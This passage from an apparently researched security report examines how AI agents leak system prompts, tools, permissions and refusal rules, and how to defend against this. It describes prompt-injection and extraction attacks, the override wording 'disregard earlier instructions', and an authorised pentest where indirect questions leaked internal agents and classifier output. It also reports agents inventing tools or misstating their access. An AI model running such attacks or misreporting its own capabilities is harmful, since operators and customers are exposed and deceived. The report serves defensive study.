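| No recovered prompt used | 13.33% |
| 0.34% | 40.67% |
| 4.79% | 52.67% |
| 10.38% | 70.67% |
| 16.53% | 54.00% |
| 19.96% | 66.67% |
| 30.89% | 76.67% |

By the paper's definition, the adversarial utility of the recovered prompts ranges from 27.34 to 63.34 percentage points. The figures are consistent with one trial for each of the 150 prompts, with 20 successes in the table's first row and 61 to 115 in the others. But the paper's text gives the improvement from the worst-performing method as 6.67%, which doesn't match the table on any obvious reading. One of the two must be wrong, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

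The larger problem is that Li and colleagues also used a milder injection in the attacks that used a recovered prompt. The attacks without one used a blunt order to disregard earlier instructions, which developers have long trained models to resist. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the milder wording rather than from what the attacker knew.

In the row with 0.34%, the attacker had recovered almost none of the prompt's important terms, yet the injection succeeded three times as often as it did without a prompt. Li and colleagues suggest that later attacks depend on a few critical constraints and tolerate a lot of noise in the rest. That could explain good results from a partial recovery, but a text with practically no keywords seems unlikely to reveal those constraints. The milder wording, or just extra text that looks like a prompt, seems to explain much of the first 27 points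 better.

A fairer test of knowledge is to compare the six recovered prompts with one another, since those attacks used the same wording. Success tends to rise with the share of keywords recovered, from 40.67% at the bottom to 76.67% at the top, although the row with 16.53% is far from the trend. This suggests that knowledge helps somewhat, but there are only six data points, and the recovered texts also differ in length and style. The experiment needed a control in which the attacker used the milder wording with a made-up prompt or the prompt of an unrelated service. If the made-up prompt worked as well as the real one, the recovered prompt would give the attacker no advantage.

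The results also cover a narrow case. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and newer models may respond differently to both wordings. The injection only had to make the model print a harmless phrase. Getting a model to misuse a tool may be harder, because the model may be trained to refuse more strongly and software outside it can block the call.

Li and colleagues' test on agents is closer to what an operator would worry about. The injected text was on a web page and tried to make the agent abandon its task. The wording also differed less between conditions, mainly in that the attacker could name an action found in the recovered prompt. Li and colleagues report that the attack worked much better overall with the recovered prompt, but worse on one of the six agents, BrowserUse. This is somewhat better evidence that the knowledge itself helps, and it fits Eliav and colleagues'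 argument that attackers use what they learn about an agent to tailor what they plant. But the test concerns disruption, and neither test shows that a recovered prompt helps an attacker steal money or data.

### Keeping secrets and access rules out of the prompt

The most reliable protection is to put nothing in the prompt that would do much damage if it leaked. An operator can keep passwords and keys in the surrounding software, along with the access checks that OWASP wants there. If the travel planner's developer had kept the mapping key there, a leak would have revealed that the application used a mapping service but not how to use it for free.

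Most operators seem to follow this advice. Besides the 1.6% figure from Yang and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues report dropping embedded keys from an early version of their defence tests, partly because real prompts rarely contain them. But 1.6% of a very large number of applications is still a lot of keys, and an attacker can find one with very little effort.

This protection leaves the rest of the prompt exposed. A competitor can still copy the application, and a fraudster can still search the returns policy for a generous clause. Both can also read the £100 limit if the prompt mentions it, even when software enforces it.

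### Hardening the wording

Many developers add a line telling the model not to reveal its instructions. In the survey by Yang and colleagues, about 52% of the applications that leaked had such a line. The line therefore often fails, but the survey doesn't show how often it works, because the paper doesn't report how many of the 136 applications that didn't leak also had one.

Experiments give mixed results on whether instructions to protect a system prompt work. *Just Ask* reports a test of four models with three versions of each prompt: one without protection, one with a short request not to share the configuration, and one with a long warning that describes known extraction techniques. The average similarity between the recovered text and the real prompt was 0.719 without protection. The short request reduced it by 6.0% and the long warning by 18.4%. With Claude Opus 4.5, the short request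 made the recovered text very slightly more accurate. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) found protective instructions effective, but tested only attacks that its researchers wrote by hand.

Part of the disagreement again comes from the measure. Li and colleagues also tested a protective instruction against their own method. It reduced similarity in meaning only from 81.41 to 72.64, but cut the share of keywords recovered from 49.90% to 14.60%, a relative drop of about 70%. *Just Ask* measured only similarity, and its test prompts came from the models' own self-descriptions, so it may well understate the benefit of such an instruction. Li and colleagues may overstate it, because they did not design any of the attacks to get past a defence, and a real attacker would probably adapt.

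Yang and colleagues offer an explanation for why these instructions fail. A model produces text one token at a time, and for each new token it assigns weights, called attention, to everything it has read so far. The researchers compared the attention on the protective instruction with the attention on the attacker's query in three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When the prompt leaked, the instruction tended to have a smaller share from the first token of the reply. The raw scores for the query were only a little higher, but the model turns them into weights with an exponential function, which makes a small difference much larger.

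The researchers then built a defence on this finding by adding a short sequence of trained numbers after the protective instruction, which shifts attention back towards it. On a scale from 1 (no leakage) to 10 (a complete leak), ordinary protective instructions scored between 4.73 and 6.14, while the new defence scored between 1.40 and 2.06 with only a small loss of usefulness. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers also trained the added numbers to produce a refusal directly. Paraphrased content still leaked in the most demanding test, which used the real prompt to help choose the attacker's best attempts.

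Operators who rent a model usually can't add trained numbers to its input. *PSM* (2025) describes an alternative that needs no access to the model's internals. It searches for protective wording that balances reducing leakage against keeping the application useful.

A hardened prompt is still in the model's context, and a useful agent has to act on it. According to *PromptKeeper* (2024), even ordinary questions about what an assistant can do may reveal parts of its prompt, since prompts typically describe the assistant's role and constraints. The shop can't forbid its agent to discuss refunds without making it useless to customers. The protective text can also leak. In 0.8% of the leaks Yang and colleagues found, the prompt contained internal rules for resisting jailbreaks and injections, from which an attacker can learn what the operator has anticipated.

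### Replacing the prompt with a proxy

Another approach is to replace the readable prompt with a proxy that makes the model behave the same way. The proxy may be text that looks like nonsense to a person, or numbers fed directly into the model. An attacker who recovers it can learn little from it about the operator's rules. In *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024), an extraction attempt that had reproduced an entire ordinary prompt produced only a brief role-play reply from the disguised one, without the critical instructions.

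Proxies leaked the least of the existing defences that Yang and colleagues compared, scoring between 1.08 and 1.95 on the ten-point scale. But they also made ordinary replies noticeably worse. Reply quality, on a similar scale where higher is better, was between 3.98 and 5.34 with a proxy and between 6.00 and 7.63 with defences that only changed the wording. The researchers explain that a proxy learns the prompt's effects from a limited set of examples, so it can miss rules they don't cover. In a further test with three agents, one such proxy preserved the behaviour of an agent whose prompt mainly set a persona, but substantially damaged that of an agent with many complex rules.

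This is a poor trade for the kitchenware shop because its prompt is mostly rules. If the proxy lost the exception for damaged sale items, the agent could wrongly refuse refunds, which could harm the shop more than a leak would. The shop also rents its model, and Zheng and colleagues point out that ProxyPrompt, a defence of this kind, requires access to the model's weights and a way to feed numbers into it in place of text, so the model provider would have to offer the defence as a service.

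A proxy also protects only the wording of the instructions. An attacker can still learn how the agent behaves by watching it, and any tool definitions that remain as text can leak separately. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) monitors for extraction attempts by looking for patterns across a user's queries, but such monitoring has the same limit.

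## What agents say about their tools, permissions and refusals

An attacker can plan around an agent's instructions without knowing their exact wording. It may be enough to know that a kitchenware shop's agent can issue refunds but refuses any over £100, and the agent may well tell a customer both facts. Researchers have measured how often agents answer questions about their tools and limits. They have less often checked whether the answers are true, even though a language model can fluently describe a tool it doesn't have.

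### Plain questions to public assistants

In 2026 Akamai put simple questions to chat assistants on more than 170 websites from Cisco's Umbrella ranking of 500,000 popular internet domains. Dozens of the sites were in the top 100,000. Akamai concentrated on assistants from specialist vendors and left out those that companies had built themselves, because it expected vendors to supply better default protections. If simple questions worked on the vendors' assistants, company-built ones were probably at least as exposed.

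The researchers asked each question in a single plain message. They asked what an assistant could do and what it would refuse. They also asked whether it could search a collection of documents, access private data or act through tools, and whether it automatically took in material from systems such as support tickets. They didn't try to trick the assistants, extract their system prompts or build up trust over a long conversation.

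Akamai seems to have counted a question as successful whenever the assistant answered it, even if the answer was no. The last column therefore multiplies the previous two to give the share of assistants that said yes, out of all those asked.

| Question about | Answered | Said yes, of those that answered | Said yes, of all asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assistant can do | 85% | not a yes-or-no question | |
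| What it will refuse | 40% | not a yes-or-no question | |
| Searching documents or a knowledge base | 54% | 100% | 54% |
| Taking in material automatically | 56% | 37% | 21% |
| Access to private or confidential data | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| Acting through tools | 45% | 24% | 11% |

Of the assistants asked about their tools, 45% answered and 24% of those revealed tools, which is about 11% of all those asked (0.45 × 0.24 = 0.108). About 34% answered without disclosing any tools. Quoting the 45% as the share that revealed tools would overstate it about fourfold. Akamai put some questions only to subsets of the assistants and doesn't give the subset sizes, so these percentages can't be turned into reliable counts.

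Akamai also asked a smaller group of assistants to list their tools, and half produced a list or something like one. That is hard to reconcile with the 11%. Perhaps Akamai picked assistants that already seemed to have tools, or its category of "tool-like descriptions" included ordinary accounts of what an assistant helps with.

The 85% is the rate at which agents answered questions, not the rate of harmful disclosure. Much of it is ordinary help, since a shop's assistant that couldn't tell customers what it does would be close to useless. Akamai accepts that not every answer was sensitive, though it thinks many gave more detail than the user needed. It doesn't report how many answers were of each kind. Akamai also sells a product, Firewall for AI, that monitors for this kind of questioning, so it has a commercial reason to treat capability questions as the first stage of an attack. None of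 this makes the figures wrong, but it does affect how they should be interpreted.

Akamai calls its results a lower bound, because a patient attacker would get more out of the same assistants. That is reasonable for the number of assistants that will answer, but it doesn't hold for the number that will answer truthfully, since the researchers mostly had no configuration to check the answers against.

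The researchers could tell that some answers were wrong. Every assistant that answered the question about private data denied having access to any. But when the researchers reviewed some of the conversations by hand, they found assistants that must have had sensitive information to do the jobs they had described. Akamai attributes the denials to training that led the models to hide data they knew about. Another possibility is that the models got the question before any private data had entered their context. In the refund example, the order record enters the context only after the model calls the look-up tool. Before that call, the model may deny having customer data because none is in its context, even though the system can retrieve it.

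### A test with a known answer

Researchers can judge an agent's answers more easily when they have set up the agent themselves. *Interrogators* (2025), written by Michael Samson for the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, introduces a program that questions an agent through its ordinary chat interface, without access to the agent's source code. The program, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, first establishes the agent's general capabilities and then looks for the specific tools behind each one.

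Samson tested it on an open-source banking agent whose developers had made it vulnerable on purpose, for training. He used three configurations and ran the program 20 times on each:

- the agent with its two original banking functions,
- the same agent with a set of Gmail tools added through an MCP server,
- a version with no tools at all, to see whether the program would report tools that didn't exist.

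The program found both functions in 19 of the 20 runs on the original agent and missed both in the other run. Samson attributes the miss to a temporary error. The program reported no functions in any run on the version with no tools.

In the Gmail version, the program found the first nine functions in every run but found later ones less and less often. One tool for removing labels turned up in 75% of runs, another in 55%, and the tool for replying to an email in only 45%. SANS Institute attributes the decline to the limit of five rounds of questioning that Samson set for the tests, which was too low for a long list. That seems likely because the tools the program missed came last, but only runs with a higher limit could confirm it.

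The order in which tools drop off the list is unrelated to how dangerous they are. Labels are harmless, but an email tool can be used to send data out, and someone auditing this agent with a single run would more likely than not have missed it. The SANS Institute therefore advises security teams to run the program several times and adjust the limit. The program also recorded some tools twice or under garbled names, and when a tool was itself an agent, it didn't find that agent's tools.

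The agent's fixed prompts did not describe the Gmail tools, but this made no difference because the model received the tool definitions through MCP. But the agent was also an easy target, since nothing in its design discouraged disclosure. Samson's figures show what a questioner can learn from a cooperative agent, and a public agent with filters and a cautious model would probably reveal less.

### Why an agent's account of itself can be wrong

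When an agent describes its tools, it can list tools it doesn't have, leave out tools it does have, or list tools that the surrounding software will never let it use.

The best measurements of invented tools come from Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*. For each of 296 tools, they wrote a request that a model could satisfy only by using that tool, then withheld it. In one version of the test the model had no tools, and in the other it had a single irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Another model judged whether the reply made up a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

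| Model | Hallucinated with no tools | Hallucinated with an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on a reasoning model's outputs | 74.3% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

Reasoning made the problem worse in every pair that Yin and colleagues compared. To test whether the reasoning or the extra training was responsible, they trained the standard Qwen2.5-7B in two ways that differed only in whether the model had to reason before calling a tool. Its rate with no tools rose from 34.8% to 41.4% without the reasoning step and to 90.2% with it.

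These models are small, and old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to current commercial agents. The contrast between the two columns is more likely to hold for newer models. Qwen3-32B rarely made up a tool when it had none, but with one irrelevant tool available it went wrong about half the time. Most deployed agents have some tools, and customers often ask for things those tools can't do.

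Samson's program found no invented tools in 20 runs, but this doesn't necessarily contradict Yin and colleagues' findings. His program asked the agent about its tools, whereas they gave models a task and observed what the models did. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) argues more generally that judging its own limits and solving a problem are fundamentally different tasks for a model. A model may describe its tools correctly when a customer asks, then later write as if it had checked a delivery with a courier it can't contact.

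An agent may leave a tool out of its answers for several reasons. The questioner may stop too early, as in Samson's tests, or the agent may not yet have loaded the tool's definition. The operator may also have told the model to deny having the tool, though whether an agent should ever do that is a separate question.

An agent may also name a tool that it isn't allowed to use. A model's context can contain definitions of tools meant for somebody else, for example when several departments share one server. Many operators therefore state in the prompt which tools the agent may call. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) tested this approach on 200 tasks, each written so that a forbidden tool looked like the best choice. The models saw between 71 and 182 tools at a time. In one condition, they had no guidance. In another, the system prompt listed the permitted tools by name and forbade all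 others. In a third, a proxy removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model received it.

| Model | Chose a forbidden tool: no guidance | With a written prohibition | With forbidden tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, because a model can't pick a tool it has never seen, and the proxy checks each call again in case the model guesses a name. The other figures are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Uppala required the models to call some tool every time, so they had no way to decline. A further test allowed them to decline and used requests that the permitted tools couldn't satisfy. With only the written prohibition, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool in 99% of cases, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so in only 35%. An operator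 couldn't have told from the models' general ability which ones would follow the written prohibition.

The host application can also enforce its own limits. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes an extension to MCP in which the host keeps a closed list of permitted tools for each server. If the model requests a tool that isn't on the list, the host denies the request before sending any data to the server, even if the server advertises that tool. An agent in this setup might truthfully tell a customer that it has a tool for deleting emails, even though the host would block every attempt to use it.

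### Connectors that change after approval

An accurate list of an agent's tools may soon go out of date. Claude and ChatGPT, for example, use connectors to work with a user's files or messages in outside services such as Dropbox or Slack. On 21 July 2026, Antipov (2026) reported in the headline of *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту?* ("Think you know what rights you gave your AI agent?") that a third of these connectors had changed their permissions in six weeks.

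The original study, PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, supports a weaker claim. PromptArmor, a security company, followed 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June. It found that 931 of them, or 37%, changed in some respect, but "some respect" includes new tools and reworded descriptions as well as permissions. The changes to connectors that were already live included:

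- 1,686 new tools,
- 1,127 rewritten tool descriptions,
- 664 tools that began to accept different inputs,
- 283 connectors that began to add their own instructions to the model's context,
- 86 new permission scopes, which are the categories of access that a connector asks the user to grant,
- 21 connectors that had only been able to read data and gained tools to create, edit or delete it.

If each of the 86 new permission scopes had belonged to a different connector, about 3% of connectors would have added one. The real share is probably smaller, because three connectors appear to account for 57 of the new scopes. Slack went from one scope to 34, Brex added 16 and Dropbox added eight.

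The headline was still right to treat the changes as a matter of access. A new tool can let an agent do more without any new scope if the old scope was broad enough to cover it. Dropbox's connector grew from eight tools to 24 during the study. The number that could write data rose from three to ten, and the number that ChatGPT marks as destructive, because they can delete or overwrite files, rose from none to four. According to PromptArmor, such changes rarely come with a notice or a new request for consent. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors connectors for changes, so it gains if customers worry about them, but anyone with access to the two directories could repeat the counts.

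Academic studies also find that MCP servers change rapidly. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared the first and latest versions of servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. Over twelve weeks, the share of remote servers that still worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. The public registry of MCP servers doesn't help outsiders track changes to tools, because its records have no place for tool definitions. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined 72,606 version records from 21,643 servers and found no tool definitions. To get a server's current list of tools, someone has to request it from the server or ask an agent that uses the server.

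Any list of an agent's tools goes out of date as the tools change, whether an attacker or the operator made it. An attacker who planned around a tool that has since been removed has wasted the effort, but needs only one entry that is still correct. The operator's security review is sound only if the whole list is still correct, and nobody at the operator has reviewed the new tools.

Suppose the company that handles the kitchenware shop's orders adds a tool for changing delivery addresses. The shop's software requests the tool list as usual, and the agent can then redirect parcels, though nobody at the shop approved this. A fixed list of permitted tools would prevent this. It wouldn't block a rewritten description of a permitted tool, though, and a new description can change when the model calls that tool.

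PromptArmor suggests that organisations judge a connector's future risk partly by how often it has changed before. But *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed an MCP registry for 89 days, found that auditors who use past changes to choose what to re-check will miss some of what needs checking. It recommends tying each approval to the exact content the reviewer saw, so that any edit cancels the approval, and periodically re-checking everything.

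### Error messages and the login page

An agent can reveal a limit without describing it. The idea is much older than language models. Besides ATLAS, MITRE keeps a catalogue of common software weaknesses. One entry, *CWE-204*, first submitted in 2006, covers the "observable response discrepancy", a difference between a program's responses that reveals something about its internal state to someone who shouldn't know it.

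The entry's example is a login page that shows one message when the username doesn't exist and another when the username exists but the password is wrong. The messages help forgetful users, but the difference between them lets a stranger find out which usernames are real, and a real username is half of what the stranger needs to log in. The remedy is to show the same message in both cases.

The kitchenware agent could have the same weakness. Suppose a customer asks about order 4472, which belongs to someone else. If the agent replies that it can't discuss another customer's order, it confirms that the order exists. It can avoid this by saying that it can't find an order with that number on this account, and giving the same reply for numbers that were never issued.

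A programmer can write identical messages for two cases on a login page, but a language model composes a new reply each time. If the model has information that distinguishes the two cases, its tone or what it offers to do next may reveal the difference. Instructing it to hide the difference is a weak safeguard. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, told models not to confirm or deny guesses about a secret code, and still observed one whose way of refusing could have confirmed a guess. The shop would do better to have the order company's server return the same error in both cases, so that the model has no difference to reveal.

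This advice is in tension with the MCP recommendation to pass detailed errors to the model so that it can correct a failed call and retry. MITRE recognises the same tension for human users, and recommends that error messages include only the details their intended audience needs, without being so cryptic that they confuse people or so detailed that they expose more than the developer intended. For an agent, a workable approach is to explain what was wrong with the input and leave out other information held on the server. For example, an error can safely include the rule that a date must be in the future, but it shouldn't include whose order a number matches or which fraud check a refund failed.

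An agent can also reveal a protected value while refusing to disclose it. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, placed protected values in the context of nine model configurations and tried to extract them. Of 895 adversarial trials, 52 ended with a protected value in the final answer. In 25 of these, the model complied with the request. In the other 27, it refused but quoted the value in its refusal, much as the kitchenware agent might say that it isn't allowed to mention the £100 limit. Three of the nine configurations never leaked a value, so the fault is avoidable. But a reviewer who skipped refusals when searching the logs would have missed more than half of the leaks.

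Lee and Lee had better results when they kept the values away from the model. In a separate test, protected fields reached the model in all 105 cases when a rule in the prompt was meant to stop them, and in none when software removed them as the tool returned its data. However, the software removed only the fields it was set to remove. In seven further cases, the sensitive value was elsewhere in the data and reached the model every time.

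### Refusals, blocks and enforced limits

When a customer asks for a £140 refund and doesn't get it, there are at least three possible reasons, and the customer may see much the same apology for each.

| What stopped the refund | What the customer may learn | What it shows about the £100 limit |
|---|---|---|
| The model declined to request it | The rule as the model words it, which may be inaccurate | The model followed the rule this time, but possibly nothing else enforces it |
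| A filter blocked the message or the reply | Usually a stock sentence | Nothing, since the filter reacted to the text and not to the amount |
| The shop's software or the payment server rejected the call | Whatever the error contained, as the model retells it | Something outside the model enforced it on this call |

A model's refusal is the least dependable of these, because it can change with the customer's wording and even between identical attempts. Uppala's results show how far a written rule can fail under pressure. A program that checks a refund against a £100 limit gives the same result whatever the customer wrote.

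A customer may not be able to tell from the agent's explanation what stopped a refund. After a rejected call, the model might write that store policy doesn't allow the refund when the payment server was actually down. The operator can easily find the cause if its software records which component stopped each request. Without such a record, a month of declined refunds is no evidence that any program checks the amount. An outside assessor who has only the chat window lacks this record.

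### How much of an explanation to give

An honest customer benefits from knowing why the agent refused. If the agent explains that refunds over £100 need a member of staff and offers to pass the case on, the customer can act on that. If the agent refuses without explanation, the customer may rephrase the request repeatedly, which is annoying and fills the logs with messages that look like probing.

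In *From Recon to Free Flights*, a follow-up to Akamai's survey, Amit (2026) describes how an attacker might learn an agent's rules from the way it words its refusals. In the scenario, a fictional AI travel agent has access to flight bookings and payments. The attacker works out what the agent requires before it will issue a ticket, and gets a confirmed flight that nobody has paid for.

The scenario shows that the wording of refusals could help an attacker, but because it is invented, it can't show how often that happens. The damage came from the flight server, which issued the ticket without checking the payments database for a matching payment because its developers had left that check to the agent. If the server had checked, the attacker would not have got the ticket, even knowing the rule. Amit recommends that every tool check its own inputs, and that a person confirm high-value actions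 through a process outside the agent's control.

The risk of explaining a refusal depends mostly on whether anything outside the prompt enforces the rule. If the payment server rejects every refund above £100, a fraudster who learns the limit can ask for £99, but could have found the limit by trying a few amounts. A shop that still prefers not to publish the limit can keep it out of the model's context. If the limit exists only in the prompt, the fraudster can learn from the explanation which instruction to attack, and the shop should enforce the limit outside the prompt before it changes how the agent words its refusals.

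Some explanations are worth withholding even when enforcement is sound, and fraud-detection rules are the clearest example. A customer whose refund request has been passed to staff doesn't need to know that two claims in one season triggered the review, and someone planning a third claim would find that useful. MITRE's entry likewise advises that error messages shouldn't reveal how a program detected the error.

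By this standard, much of what Akamai's assistants disclosed about their boundaries looks mild. The 40% that answered often named broad categories, such as confidential data, internal systems, unauthorised actions, and legal or financial advice. Akamai thinks such answers help an attacker judge which language will trigger a refusal. They may help a little, but most people would guess that a shop's chatbot won't hand over internal data or give legal advice. An answer that gave a threshold, or an exception to a rule, would help an attacker much more, but Akamai doesn't report how many answers were that specific.

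### An assistant that refused and leaked anyway

Akamai's figures and the surveys of leaked prompts both measure how agents respond to fairly direct questions. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026), published by the French security company Quarkslab on 26 November 2026, shows why a good score on such questions can mislead. It describes an authorised test of a customer's support assistant before its launch. The operator had instructed the assistant in its system prompt not to discuss itself, and by the usual measure this rule worked well. The testers made more than 200 attempts, and the system prompt never leaked. The first 129 attempts asked the assistant about itself, and all of them failed.

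Later attempts, which didn't ask about the assistant directly, returned almost all the rest of its internal state. This included the names of the separate agents behind the chat window and of the component that chose between them, the tools they called and the values they passed, and documents from the knowledge base, including internal procedures for support staff. The assistant also returned the output of the classifier meant to screen conversations for safety.

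El Yadini explains that the rule in the prompt led the model to check the user's question but not its own answer. A request that didn't look like a question about the assistant got through, and the software sent the model's output to the user without checking or changing it. He concludes that filtering the output is the only reliable fix.

That conclusion is persuasive for tool calls and classifier results, which don't belong in a reply to a customer and which a program can recognise fairly easily. It is less persuasive for the documents, because a support assistant's job is to paraphrase documents, and an output filter may not recognise a paraphrased staff procedure. The operator could protect those procedures more simply by keeping them out of the knowledge base the assistant uses to answer the public.

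To protect the customer, El Yadini reproduced the weakness on a mock assistant for an invented health insurer. He didn't know which model the customer used, so he chose one himself. He notes that the mock-up shows how the leak happens but not how often attempts succeed. Still, one such case is enough to show that an agent's refusal to talk about its tools is poor evidence that it won't reveal them.

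### OpenClaw's low rating

OpenClaw's threat model includes asking the agent about its tools. The developers rate the remaining risk as low because "tools are generally documented", but suggest that operators consider controlling which tools are visible. They rate questions meant to extract private data from the current session as a medium risk.

This argument is sensible for OpenClaw itself, because its code is open and an attacker can read what its standard tools do without messaging the agent. The argument is weaker for an agent that a company has assembled privately, such as the kitchenware agent, whose tools no public document lists. Even OpenClaw's documentation describes the tools that exist but not which ones a particular user has switched on or added, and an attacker choosing between targets would want to know that.

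Akamai and OpenClaw largely agree about whether agents will answer, but they disagree about how useful the answers are to an attacker, which neither has measured. Akamai counted answers but didn't attack the assistants that gave them, and OpenClaw's rating, given in a table, is a judgement. The closest measurement is still the experiment by Li and colleagues with recovered system prompts, which suggested that knowing more about a target helps an attacker somewhat.

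OpenClaw's rating is probably right for bare tool names in a system where software checks every call. Many names are easy to guess anyway, since a shop whose returns page offers refunds by chat must have a tool that issues them. The rating would be too low for a shop whose only limit on refunds is a sentence in the prompt, because an attacker who learns that the refund tool exists then knows that one successful injection could produce a refund.

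## Agent cards and tool lists that machines can read

The kitchenware shop can instruct its agent not to discuss its tools with customers, but if it wants other people's software to use the agent, it can't hide the agent from that software. Suppose a customer's shopping agent is looking for a shop that takes back cracked kettles, and it hasn't been programmed to deal with this particular shop. It first has to find out that the support agent exists, what it does and where to send a request, all in a format that a program can read.

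An A2A agent publishes a machine-readable card describing itself, and an MCP server returns a list of its tools when a client requests it. An attacker's software can read these descriptions just as easily, so operators have to decide how much to include and who can see them.

### Why A2A agents publish cards

Under the A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, now at version 1.0, agents work together using their declared capabilities and the messages they exchange, without sharing their plans, memory or tool implementations. An unfamiliar agent has only the declaration to go on, so every A2A server must make available a card declaring its capabilities, though it doesn't have to make the card available to everyone.

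Client software can fetch a card from a fixed path on the operator's domain, query a registry that collects cards, or use an address that a developer has entered by hand. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A*, a guide written for an earlier version of the protocol, recommends the fixed path for public agents and lists automated discovery by crawlers as one of its advantages. Anyone with a list of domains can check each one for a card. Registries are less predictable because A2A has no standard one. Ghumare (2026) points out in *A2A v1.0* that operators with many agents have to build or buy their own index.

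### What a card contains

Eight of the fourteen fields in a version 1.0 card are required: the agent's name, description, version, skills, capabilities (optional protocol features such as streaming), supported interfaces, and default input and output formats. The optional fields are the provider, a link to documentation, an icon, signatures, and two fields about logging in, so a card can be valid without a signature or any mention of login.

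*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) identifies four fields in an agent card that contain natural language for a model to read: the name, the description, the skills and the provider. Skills have the most text. Each has its own name, description and tags, and may include sample requests.

If the kitchenware shop joined A2A, its card might look like this, with notes in brackets in place of real addresses:

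```json
{
  "name": "Kitchenware Support",
  "description": "Helps customers with orders and refunds.",
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "provider": {
    "organization": "The Kitchenware Shop",
    "url": "(the shop's website)"
  },
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "url": "(the agent's address)",
    "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": false, "extendedAgentCard": true },
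  "securitySchemes": {
    "customerLogin": {
      "openIdConnectSecurityScheme": {
        "openIdConnectUrl": "(the login service's address)"
      }
    }
  },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "order-status",
      "name": "Order status",
      "description": "Finds an order and reports where it is.",
      "tags": ["orders", "delivery"]
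    },
    {
      "id": "refunds",
      "name": "Refunds",
      "description": "Arranges refunds for items that arrived damaged.",
      "tags": ["refunds", "returns"]
    }
  ]
}
```

| Field | What a customer's software learns | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Name, description, provider | Who runs the agent and what it is for | Whose agent it is, and that it handles money |
| Version | Whether a saved copy of the card is out of date | When the operator changes the agent |
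| Supported interfaces | Where to send a request, and in what format | The same |
| Capabilities | Whether replies arrive in pieces, and whether a fuller card exists | That the shop shows more to callers who log in |
| Security schemes | How to log in | Which login service the shop uses |
| Input and output modes | What kinds of content to send and expect | Whether the agent reads files or images as well as text |
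| Skills | Whether the agent can help with this task | That the agent can arrange refunds |

The card doesn't include the £100 limit, the names of the two tools, the model or the company that runs the order system, and none of the fourteen fields requires them. A skill is different from a tool. The A2A specification describes a skill as "largely a descriptive concept", something the agent is likely to do well, so a card shows only the agent's stated capabilities.

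An attacker could have learned most of this from the shop's returns page. The card mainly saves the attacker labour, since a program can compare thousands of cards much faster than a person can read as many returns pages.

An operator can easily give away too much in the free text. Someone at the shop might add to the refund skill's description that claims under £100 don't need a photograph, hoping to save other agents a wasted message. That would help fraudsters as well as shopping agents. The specification advises against putting credentials or internal implementation details in a public card, and the A2A Project's guide adds the addresses of internal agents and descriptions of sensitive skills to that list. Neither specifically mentions business rules like this one, so the shop has to notice the problem itself.

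### Fuller cards for callers who log in

Version 1.0 lets an operator keep a second, fuller card for authenticated clients. The public card must include a notice that the fuller card exists. A client logs in using one of the methods listed on the public card and requests the fuller one, which may include extra skills, rate limits or settings for a particular organisation. The server may also return different versions of the fuller card to different clients.

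The specification advises operators not to include anything in the fuller card that an attacker could exploit if it leaked, such as internal addresses. This is sensible because a client's model may read the card and later repeat it to someone else.

Companies use these options differently. Vectara's *A2A Protocol* documentation describes the fuller card for logged-in callers as identical to the public one. Corti's *Agent cards* describes cards at the standard location that the server returns only to callers with an access token. Elastic's *Get A2A agent card* lists a specific read privilege that callers need. An outsider checking domains for cards couldn't read Corti's or Elastic's, even though both companies support the protocol.

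A proposal on the website of the IETF, which develops internet standards, would allow finer control by letting agent cards disclose skills, additional interfaces, login methods and provider details selectively. It is an Internet-Draft, an early-stage document that the IETF hasn't adopted as a standard.

### How many agents publish a card

Public cards are still rare. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues requested a card from each of 36.1 million registered domains listed in the March 2026 index of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They found 310 valid cards, about 9 per million domains.

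*Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (Lane, 2026) found a far higher rate among companies that offer APIs. Of 22,341 hosts in a catalogue of such companies, 20,185 answered, and 65 providers had a card. Lane reports this as 0.29% of the reachable hosts, but 0.29% is the share of all hosts tried, and the share of those that answered is 0.32%, or about 3,200 per million.

Most of the gap must come from the choice of hosts, since a company that sells programming interfaces is much more likely to try A2A than an ordinary business with a website. Lane's list also included developer portals and documentation sites, whereas Guirao Aguilera and colleagues seem to have tried only the main registered domains. Lane also checked both the current path and the one A2A used before version 0.3. Fifteen of the 65 providers still had their card at the old path, which current software doesn't check.

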